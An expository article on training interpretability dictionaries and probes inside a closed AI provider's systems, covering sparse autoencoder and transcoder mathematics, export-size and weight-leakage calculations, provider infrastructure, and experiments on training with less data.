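# Training sparse dictionaries and probes on closed AI models without exporting activations

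## What dictionaries and probes are, and what it means to train them inside a provider's systems

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. For language models, researchers base these explanations on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one point in its network for one token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers collect many activations and train small auxiliary networks on them. Some of these networks split each activation into parts that a person may be able to interpret. Others, called probes, detect a single labelled property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack.

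Anyone who holds a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can collect as many activations as they like. But many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their providers keep the weights private and sell access through an interface that returns text. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which describes a remote service for experiments on the internals of open-weight models, notes that commercial interfaces do not offer activations. A provider could copy activations out to researchers, but they are bulky and contain a good deal of information about the model. The alternative is in-boundary training, in which the provider trains the auxiliary network inside the provider boundary (the computers and staff procedures within which it keeps weights and activations) and exports only the finished result. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how practical the training is and how much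 an outsider could learn about the model from the exported file.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, begins by looking up a vector for each token of the input. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, both blocks read from a shared running vector by a linear projection and write to it by adding their output. This running vector is the residual stream. At layer i, for one token,

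r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's initial vector. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A place in the network where someone reads activations is a site; common choices are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after a given layer.

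A single coordinate of an activation often doesn't stand for one thing. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect it to, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to compensate, and have a model that behaves identically. Inside the MLP there is more reason to expect it, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Researchers call these coordinates neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

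The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained very small networks to compress input features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, and with all features present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored more than two, as directions that were not all perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere, because the presence of one looks like a slight presence of its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together. If large models do the same, their meaningful units are directions in activation space, and these outnumber the neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* supports this picture. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for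 DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

Neurons may be more useful than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where individual coordinates have no special role. Using the neurons just before the MLP's final linear map instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of assigning credit, roughly 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, about as few units as a learned dictionary needed. The evidence is narrow, because the main test used simple templated sentences. The method also helps outsiders less than it helps the provider, because it computes gradients through the model for each prompt, which requires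 access to the running model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate a model's activations. The word also serves for the file that holds it. The standard way to learn one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active parts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it by two equations:

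f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input x is an activation with n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function σ, which yields M numbers, with M much larger than n. Each of these M entries is a latent. The decoder then adds up the columns of W_dec, one direction per latent, each weighted by how strongly its latent is active. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss

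L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

in which the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of latents that are not zero. The coefficient λ sets the exchange rate: a high value gives few active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values. TopK SAEs keep the K largest and zero the rest. McDougall and colleagues use the JumpReLU function, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero.

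A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two dimensions and the dictionary three latents, with decoder directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8).

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, with zero biases and a threshold of 0.3 for every latent. The products of the activation x = (2, 0.2) with the three directions are 2, −1.04 and −1.36. Only the first exceeds 0.3, so latent 1 is active with strength 2 and the others are zero, which gives f = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is x̂ = (2, 0), which omits the 0.2 in the second coordinate, so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. With λ = 0.1 and one active latent, the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14.

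If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, then x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.4, 0.8), and the products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.88. The right two latents are active, but at 0.4 instead of 1, because the two directions partly cancel each other. The reconstruction is (0.16, 0.32), which has the right direction but only two fifths of the right length, and the loss rises to 0.288 + 0.2 = 0.488. This interference is why the method relies on few features being present at once. Training would find better encoder weights and biases, but three directions in a plane can never be wholly independent.

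The toy dictionary consists of 20 numbers: six in each matrix, three encoder biases, two decoder biases and three thresholds. In general, a JumpReLU SAE has 2nM + 2M + n numbers. This count doesn't depend on how many activations the training run used, so the finished file can be far smaller than the training data.

### Transcoders and probes

An SAE describes what is present at a site but not how the model computed it. A transcoder approximates the computation by learning to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but the loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where y is the MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who explored using transcoders to trace circuits in language models, describe a trained transcoder as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for a densely active layer.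 Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model and data and found the transcoders' latents significantly easier to interpret.

Paulo and colleagues also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map straight from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of an MLP's computation is close to linear. W_skip models that part, so the latents can be used to model the rest. W_skip is a dense matrix that gives a direct linear estimate of part of the model's own computation, so it is a natural place to look for leaks.

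Sometimes a model builds up one feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries then describe it several times. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders to deal with this, including one on Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

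ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here a^ℓ′ holds the latents encoded at layer ℓ′. The transcoder is trained to reconstruct the MLP outputs of all layers together. A model with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices, or 820 for a 40-layer model, so cross-layer transcoders take the most resources to train and are the largest to export. They can also misrepresent how the model computes its answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose circuit is known, the transcoders replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers. It also finds that common sparsity penalties encourage this substitution.

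The probe is older and much simpler. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points: they take a reading and never alter the model. For language models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the linear probe as an average over the tokens of a prompt,

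score = (1/T) Σ w·x_j + b

with T the number of tokens, x_j the activation at token j, and w a learned vector of the same length as one activation. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and training minimises the cross-entropy between that probability and a human-supplied label. If the probability passes a chosen threshold, the system flags the prompt. Google has put probes that grew out of this work into user-facing versions of Gemini, so training and running probes inside a provider's systems is already ordinary engineering. A linear probe is n + 1 numbers. The more elaborate probes that Kramár and colleagues prefer for long prompts pass each activation through a small network first and are correspondingly larger.

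A probe is trained to detect a property that someone chose in advance and had labels for. SAEs and transcoders need no labels and may reveal properties that nobody was looking for, but they require a far larger training run.

### Storing activations or streaming them

One of the two ways to feed activations to any of these trainers is to save them first. For *Gemma Scope*, the predecessor of the Gemma 3 collection, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) ran the model over the text once and saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. They then shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and a batch of near-duplicates is a poor sample. Many dictionaries could then be trained from the same store. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as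 much as generating them again. Kramár and colleagues also found it easier to load their activations once than to keep fetching them, because their probes passed over the same data 1,000 times.

The other way is to stream the activations. The model processes some text, the trainer uses the resulting activations to update the dictionary once, and the system then discards them. The library *Sparsify*, from the research group EleutherAI, works like this. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this requires no storage but slows experimentation, because every new choice of settings means running the model again. Lieberum and colleagues expected streaming to be the better choice when disk space is short, disks are slow, or the researcher knows the right settings in advance.

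Exporting activations is not technically necessary because a dictionary can be trained on a stream of them. In the Gemma Scope runs, each update used 4,096 activations. After an update, those activations can be discarded, and only the dictionary's parameters must be kept. A provider that prefers to store activations can do so on its own disks, with the same result for the outsider.

Some training requires more than exported activations. McDougall and colleagues train a few of their dictionaries with a final phase that uses splicing, which means replacing the model's own activation with the dictionary's reconstruction during a run. They then adjust the dictionary so that the model's next-token predictions change as little as possible. This requires gradients that pass through the model itself, so a trainer inside the provider boundary could do it, but a researcher with only exported activations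 could not.

Iteration is the harder problem, because dictionary training takes a lot of trial and error over λ, the number of latents and the site. An outsider who must submit each attempt for approval will make fewer attempts. Settling most choices on an open model of similar design should help. So should asking for several dictionaries with different values of λ, all trained on one stream, so that the compute-heavy pass through the large model happens only once.

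### From submission to exported file

The idea of bringing the analysis to the model predates the current methods. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) suggested that developers let academic researchers run interpretability tests on private models at arm's length. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes working software for the general pattern, built by the nonprofit OpenMined. An outside researcher proposes a question and the code to answer it, the system's owner reviews and approves the proposal, the code runs on the owner's side, and the researcher receives only the answer. In one case, the video platform Dailymotion gave researchers mock data to write their code against, then ran the approved code on its real recommendation records.

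To train a dictionary this way, the researcher first chooses a site, a type of dictionary, a number of latents and a target sparsity, and rehearses on an open model, which takes the place of the mock data. The researcher then submits a configuration and either a text corpus or the name of a public one. The configuration can be very short. A *Sparsify* job, for example, is a single command that names a model, a dataset and a handful of options. The researcher has to know something about the architecture to name a site, though a provider could accept a description such as "the residual stream halfway through the layers".

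The provider is least exposed when its own staff run their own trainer with the researcher's settings. If the researcher needs a new method, the provider has to run outside code next to its weights. Someone has to read that code, because a malicious script could copy some of the weights into the matrix labelled W_dec, where they would look like any other table of decimals. Beers and Toner report a trial in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that certified it had run only the code both sides had approved. The run took under two hours, but it was a rehearsal with the small public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner expect significant engineering work before the method fits the largest models. The provider can also admit the researcher to its systems as a kind of temporary employee,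 which solves the iteration problem but replaces technical limits with trust and contracts.

Only that last arrangement requires the researcher to see any activations. With streaming, the activations pass through the memory of the provider's processors and nobody has to look at them, though engineers who administer the machines could. If the activations are stored, anyone who can read the disks can read them.

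Before release, someone checks the quality of the trained dictionary and what it would disclose. Quality is easier to check. The checker splices the dictionary into the model, measures how much worse the predictions become, and counts the latents active per token. Those few figures can be sent out with the file. Disclosure is harder to check than it was at Dailymotion, which released a finding that its system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. A reviewer can read that finding and see what it reveals, but can't do the same with a table of several hundred million decimals. The reviewer can still confirm that the file contains only matrices of the expected shapes, remove any attached text, and perhaps repeat the run with a trusted trainer to see whether it produces a similar dictionary. The checker could be a third party working in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)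 calls a clean room, an isolated environment for examining sensitive material.

The file then leaves the provider's systems. Shevlane warns that people who share information generally cannot revoke it later and that recipients can pass it on, and both points apply fully to the file.

With the file alone, the researcher can use the directions to measure which latents resemble each other, group them, and compare one dictionary with another. With a cross-layer transcoder, multiplying decoder directions by encoder directions gives a rough map of which latents feed which, although Ameisen and colleagues found such maps often hard to interpret because of interference. But to learn whether a latent is active on a new sentence, somebody has to run the closed model on that sentence to get the x in f(x). Tracing how the model reached an answer, or changing a latent to see what happens, also requires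 the model. The public tool documented in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, for example, starts from both the model and the transcoders. An exported probe can't measure anything new either until the provider lets it be used with the model again.

An export is therefore most useful when the provider also agrees to run new text through the model and return the latents' values, or to host the dictionary and accept instructions about it. A provider that offers such a service may reasonably ask why the file has to leave at all. The best reasons are probably that an outsider can check work on a file without asking permission each time, and can make comparisons across providers.

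### What could leak

Weight leakage is information in the exported file that helps someone reconstruct the model's parameters. A little is unavoidable, because the encoder matrix of a residual-stream SAE has one column per dimension of the residual stream, which reveals the model's width to anyone who opens the file. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns of more serious leakage. It says that outsiders with activations and gradients can more easily recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even weights, and that the risk falls when the parameters stay on the developer's servers. A dictionary contains neither activations nor gradients, but it is a detailed summary of a very large number of activations, so the warning may still apply when the raw activations are not exported.

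Capability leakage is the disclosure of information that helps someone build or alter a model so that it can do what the closed model does. It is distinct from weight leakage, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) rightly lists misuse and theft or duplication as separate research questions about access. Either kind of leakage can happen without the other. A thief who recovered one matrix exactly would have stolen weights but would still have no working model. A transcoder shares no parameters with the MLP it imitates, but it reproduces part of what that MLP does, which a competitor might find useful in training its own model.

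The last thing that can leak is the text of the corpus. Training leaves some trace of it in the dictionary's parameters, but the examples distributed with a dictionary expose it more directly. A latent is a direction without a label, and researchers usually label it by reading the passages on which it is most active. Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each latent. At that rate, the examples for a dictionary of 16,384 latents contain about 21 million tokens of text, less any repeats. Pages on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, contain such fragments; one page includes a programmer's question about zip archives, a sentence from a study of selenium supplements and the opening of a North Korean diplomat's biography.

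Fragments like these do no harm when the corpus is public, but they would matter a great deal if it consisted of customers' conversations or the provider's private training data. McDougall and colleagues avoided using customers' conversations for the chat versions of Gemma by taking user prompts from public datasets and having the models write the replies. Of the three leaks, these fragments are the easiest for a provider to control, because it can train on any text and then draw the examples from a public corpus. Only the trace in the parameters would then remain a concern.

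## Calculations of how much data would have to leave

Suppose a training run uses N activations from one site, each a vector of d numbers. To hand them over, the provider would have to send N·d numbers. The dictionary that comes out of the run holds only about 2·M·d, where M is the number of latents. If every number takes the same number of bytes, exporting the dictionary instead of the activations shrinks the data by a factor of

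N·d / (2·M·d) = N / (2M)

The model's width d cancels, so the saving depends only on how many activations the run uses per latent. With two activations per latent there would be no saving, but large runs typically use tens of thousands.

### One site in a model with 70 billion weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, which includes a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, a common precision for large models, the activation for one token at one layer takes up 16,384 bytes. Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so an activation takes up about 4,000 times as much space as the token's text.

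A run of 4 billion tokens therefore starts from about 16 GB of text and produces 65.5 TB of activations at a single site. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 2.15 billion parameters and takes up 4.3 GB, so the activations are larger by a factor N/(2M) of about 15,000. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the activations would take six days to send and the dictionary 34 seconds. A linear probe takes up only about 16 KB.

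The 405B model in the same family is twice as wide, so the activations and the dictionary both double in size, to 131 TB and 8.6 GB, and the ratio between them does not change.

The size of a published dictionary is consistent with this arithmetic. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire, covers layer 50 of a model with these dimensions, and its file is also 4.3 GB. At 4 bytes per number, the file holds about 1.07 billion numbers, which at a width of 8,192 means 65,536 latents. It has half as many latents as the example and uses twice as many bytes per number.

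The factor of 15,000 assumes that the run needs billions of activations, which experiments would have to test. If 50 million were enough, they would take up about 820 GB, and exporting the dictionary instead would reduce the data transferred by a factor of only 190.

### A full set of dictionaries is larger than the model

A single dictionary in this example has about 3% as many parameters as the model, but following a computation through the network requires dictionaries in many places. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The same coverage of an 80-layer model would take 240 dictionaries. With 131,072 latents each, they would hold about 515 billion parameters, over seven times as many as the model itself.

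| Item | Numbers it holds | Size at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,193 | 16 KB |
| One dictionary, 131,072 latents | 2.15 billion | 4.3 GB |
| The model's weights | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Dictionaries for 240 sites | 515 billion | 1.03 TB |
| Activations at one site, 4 billion tokens | 32.8 trillion | 65.5 TB |
| Activations at 240 sites | 7,900 trillion | 15.7 PB |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The full set of dictionaries is 15,000 times smaller than the activations behind it, but it is large compared with the model's weights because a wide dictionary is bigger than the layer it describes. One dictionary has 2.15 billion parameters, while each layer has roughly 0.87 billion weights. The number of layers doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. Even with 16,384 latents each, the smallest width in Gemma Scope, the 240 dictionaries would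 hold 64 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model.

An export budget, a limit on how much data may leave, protects a provider against theft of the model only when exports are small. Nobody can get 140 GB of weights out through a 5 GB allowance, which is enough for one dictionary and any number of probes. But an allowance large enough for the full set of dictionaries would also be large enough for seven copies of the model.

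The safe limit is lower than the table suggests, because a thief could compress the weights first. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at 54 GB with 2 bytes per weight and 14.1 GB with 4 bits. At the same compression ratio, the 70-billion-weight model would fit into about 37 GB, roughly the size of nine dictionaries. The provider would also have to count the total exported over time, because a thief could split the copy across several exports. A lifetime limit of 10 GB would allow two dictionaries and still stop a complete copy, but not a partial one, since a single 4.3 GB file has room for about two and a half layers at full precision. A size limit also doesn't control what the parameters of an honestly trained dictionary reveal.

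Dictionaries would be smaller relative to the weights for some newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative MLPs and runs only a few of them on each token, so the number of weights can grow without a wider residual stream. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5, for example, has about 1 trillion parameters and 61 layers (LMSYS, 2026). If its residual stream were as wide as the one in the earlier example, dictionaries at three sites per layer would hold about 393 billion parameters, well under half the model's count. But they would take up 786 GB at 2 bytes per number, while a 4-bit copy of the model would take up only about 500 GB. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. On the same assumptions, its dictionaries would take up 1.2 TB and a 4-bit copy of the model 1.4 TB. A size limit could let the dictionaries out while blocking the model,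 but the margin would be small, and researchers would probably want more latents for a model that large.

### Why cross-layer transcoders grow with the square of the number of layers

For a cross-layer transcoder the factor N/(2M) no longer holds, because each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. With M latents per layer, the L encoder matrices and L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices have M·d numbers each, which makes a total of

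M·d·L(L+3)/2

Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of latents and roughly doubles the number of layers each latent writes to, so the number of parameters increases about fourfold.

In the 80-layer example, a cross-layer transcoder with 131,072 latents per layer has 3.56 trillion parameters, 51 times as many as the model, and takes up 7.1 TB. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of latents, would have 172 billion parameters in total. The inputs and outputs of all 80 MLPs, which are the training data, come to 10.5 PB for 4 billion tokens. Exporting the cross-layer transcoder instead would reduce the amount of data exported by a factor of about 1,500, a tenth of the reduction for an SAE.

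A real run shows an even smaller saving. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, their open library for training cross-layer transcoders, to train one on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. The formula gives about 20 billion parameters for the transcoder, compared with little more than 1 billion for the model itself. At 2 bytes each, the transcoder's parameters would fill about 41 GB. The run used only 300 million tokens, whose activations took up about 20 TB, so the finished transcoder is about 500 times smaller than the activations. Draye and colleagues also compressed the activations to about 4 TB, mostly by rounding each number to 8 bits, which introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. The transcoder is only about 100 times smaller than the compressed data.

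Developers avoid the worst of this growth by limiting the number of latents or layers. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across the whole model. If the total is fixed, the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For every model size, they also trained crosscoders, which are dictionaries that span several layers, and limited each to four layers. They used routines that skip inactive latents, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers and not its square. Skipping latents does not reduce the size of the exported file, which has to include all the parameters, whether or not they are active on a given token.

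A provider could reasonably treat a cross-layer transcoder as a separate kind of export, because one of useful size may exceed a limit on outgoing data that would prevent theft of the model. A single SAE fits under that limit.

### The same calculations for Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google's two collections of dictionaries are the largest public test of these figures. Both cover open-weight models, but a provider would have to handle the same amounts of data for a closed model of the same size.

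Lieberum and colleagues used 4-byte numbers throughout Gemma Scope. They report that 8 billion activations from one site of the 9B model filled about 100 TiB (110 TB), and that the same number from every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models would fill about 17 PiB. They stored 20 PiB (22.5 PB) in total, because they also needed data for longer runs of some dictionaries, a few layers of the 27B model and some spare tokens.

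They gave the wider dictionaries more tokens, but not in proportion to their width. Dictionaries with 16,384 latents had 4 billion tokens, so the saving, N/(2M), is about 122,000-fold. Those with 131,072 latents had 8 billion tokens, which reduces the saving to about 30,500-fold. The widest, with about a million latents, had 16 billion tokens and a saving of about 7,600-fold. The saving fell by a factor of 16 from the narrowest to the widest because the number of latents grew 64-fold and the number of tokens only fourfold. If other developers follow the same pattern, the most detailed dictionaries will save the least, although a 7,600-fold saving is still very large.

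The whole collection contains hundreds of billions of parameters, which take up about 1 to 4 TB at 4 bytes each. The dictionaries are therefore between 6,000 and 28,000 times smaller than the stored activations. This ratio would be higher if each set of activations had been used to train only one dictionary instead of several. The three Gemma 2 models together have roughly 39 billion weights, so the dictionaries have at least five times as many parameters as the models.

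For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB of data and trained over 1 trillion dictionary parameters. The Gemma 3 models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By the published counts, the five sizes total about 44 billion parameters, excluding the parts that process images. Each size has a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations), and each version has its own dictionaries, so the models total about 88 billion parameters. The dictionaries therefore have over 11 times as many parameters as the models they describe.

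Even that is probably a considerable underestimate, because "over 1 trillion" seems to be a conservative minimum. The 27B model has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. The technical paper lists SAEs with about 262,000 latents for every layer, at two levels of sparsity, each with 2.8 billion parameters. Across both versions of the model, the SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP output alone would number 496 and have about 1.4 trillion parameters in total. The other sites, the transcoders and the four smaller models would add to that.

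At 4 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 4 TB, about 27,000 times less than the stored data. If the collection actually has five times as many parameters, this factor falls to about 5,500. Both projects therefore support the general conclusion from the worked example that exporting dictionaries instead of activations reduces the exported data by a factor of thousands, but a comprehensive set of dictionaries is still several times larger than the model.

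### What the provider would have to build

In-boundary training reduces how much data leaves the provider's systems, but the provider still has to produce all the activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes training an SAE on activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The stored activations, from one layer over 3 billion tokens, took up about 33 TB after compression.

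Running the model on that much text is practical only with an inference server, software that rearranges the work to keep many processors busy. This makes the activations hard to collect, because the server joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list, cuts long documents into chunks and splits the model over eight GPUs, each of which holds only part of a calculation. Goodfire modified an open-source server called SGLang to collect them. Its engineers recorded the residual stream just after the server had combined the results from all eight GPUs, when each activation was complete. They had the model only process existing text, which is much faster than generating new text one token at a time. A researcher who wants activations from the model's own answers can generate the answers first and then run the model on them.

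The other difficulty was getting the activations off the GPUs without delaying the model. The modified server first makes a quick copy within the GPU's memory. A separate process moves that copy to ordinary memory, and another sorts the activations back into documents and writes them to disk. Some of this sorting is unnecessary for training alone, since the trainer shuffles the activations anyway. But anyone who later wants to see which passages activate a latent needs to know where each activation came from.

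With these changes, one machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished the job in about six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The run used about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,400 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is a small expense for a company that runs models of this size.

Training the dictionary also takes modest compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, using eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. However, even for the 9B model, training a single SAE at full speed required more than 1 GiB of activations per second. A data centre can easily supply that internally, but it would fill most of a 10-gigabit connection to an outside laboratory.

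Engineering time is probably the larger expense for the first dictionary. A closed provider has its own inference software, so it could reuse the design from Kimi K2 Thinking but would have to write its own code. It might also have to revise that code for new models. LMSYS reports that most of SGLang worked unchanged for Kimi K2.5, which resembled earlier models, but that Kimi K3 was unconventional in several places. Code that reads the residual stream at one convenient point may need less revision after such changes than code that reads many sites.

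A provider could run a request for one dictionary overnight, but a request for every layer would be a research project of its own. The run on Kimi K2 Thinking produced about 1.5 GB of compressed activations per second from one site. At the same speed, three sites in each of 61 layers would produce about 280 GB per second, and the provider would have to store all of it or train 183 dictionaries at once to keep up. For Gemma Scope, which has over 400 SAEs in its main release, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

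## Experiments on whether less data, a borrowed dictionary or a probe is enough

The calculations so far assume that training a dictionary takes billions of activations. If a few million were enough, a provider might hand them over for outsiders to train on. An outsider might also adapt a dictionary from an open model, or use a probe instead. Researchers have tried these shortcuts on open-weight models, and how well they work depends heavily on what the outsider wants to do.

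### Training on one hundredth of the data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Pythia 160M. Their full runs used 500 million activations from one layer, far fewer than the 4 to 16 billion used to train each Gemma Scope dictionary. Their smaller runs used random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million of those activations (1%, 5% or 10%). They then tested the dictionaries on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests.

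Training on a hundredth of the data made reconstruction only slightly worse. To measure this, they spliced each dictionary into the model and compared the result with deleting the activation altogether. One Gemma dictionary with 16,384 latents avoided 98.7% of the damage from deletion after training on 500 million activations, and 97.9% after training on 5 million. The small run is a little worse than these near-maximum scores suggest, because the remaining damage grew from 1.3% to 2.1%, or by about 60%.

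Sparse probing gave less consistent results. This test picks the one latent that best separates two classes of text and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new examples. Across twelve dictionaries of the early ReLU design, accuracy was 0.018 lower on average with 5 million training activations than with 500 million. The largest drop was from 0.81 to 0.76, for a Gemma dictionary. With 50 million activations, the average drop was 0.004, too small to distinguish from noise. For four dictionaries of the BatchTopK design, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, the 5-million versions scored 0.022 higher on average, but with only four dictionaries that could easily be chance.

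Results on the other tests were mixed. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and the score depends on how well the description predicts the latent's activity in other passages. Cutting the data to 5 million activations lowered this score by 0.020 for ReLU and 0.032 for BatchTopK. The runs on less data did better on absorption, a fault in which other latents partly take over a concept that should have its own latent. Another test measures targeted editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others. ReLU scores on this test fell by 0.016 on average, but the score for the sparsest of the narrower ReLU dictionaries fell from 0.48 to 0.37.

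A plain random sample seems a better default for a provider to release than one chosen for variety. Ghosh and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. The resulting latents were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse, probably because the method tends to pick unusually large activations. When it chose 5 million activations, they were on average 29% larger than those in the full stream.

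### Similar scores from different latents

A researcher who wants to claim that a model has a latent for some concept needs more than a good average score. The latent should also appear when someone trains the dictionary again with more data. Ghosh and colleagues checked this by pairing each latent in a small-data dictionary with one in the 500-million version, so that the total similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did the pairing twice, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as recovered only if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

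The table below shows the shares of latents recovered for Gemma 2 2B. The second column gives the size of the activations for a model with an 8,192-dimensional residual stream, at 2 bytes per number.

| Activations used | Size at 8,192 dimensions | Recovered latents, ReLU | Recovered latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 82 GB | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 410 GB | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 819 GB | 47% | 29% |
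| 500 million | 8.2 TB | reference | reference |

So a BatchTopK dictionary can rebuild activations nearly as well as the reference while sharing hardly any latents with it. Some resemblance appears early. At 5 million activations, the two pairings already agreed on the partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. But paired latents can represent different things. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU latents, the first was described as words about medical topics such as cancer, and the second as mathematical expressions and code.

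This is possible because different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the full-data dictionary as the total grows, but their proof assumes, among other things, that a single best dictionary exists, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Neither is safe to assume for a real model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that classical theory does not guarantee a unique answer under weak conditions.

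It is hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the shortage of data. Paulo and Belrose found earlier that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values also learn substantially different latents. The 29% should therefore be compared with the match between two full runs with different starting values, which could be well below 100%. But some of the matches may come from the runs sharing the same starting values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated random values.

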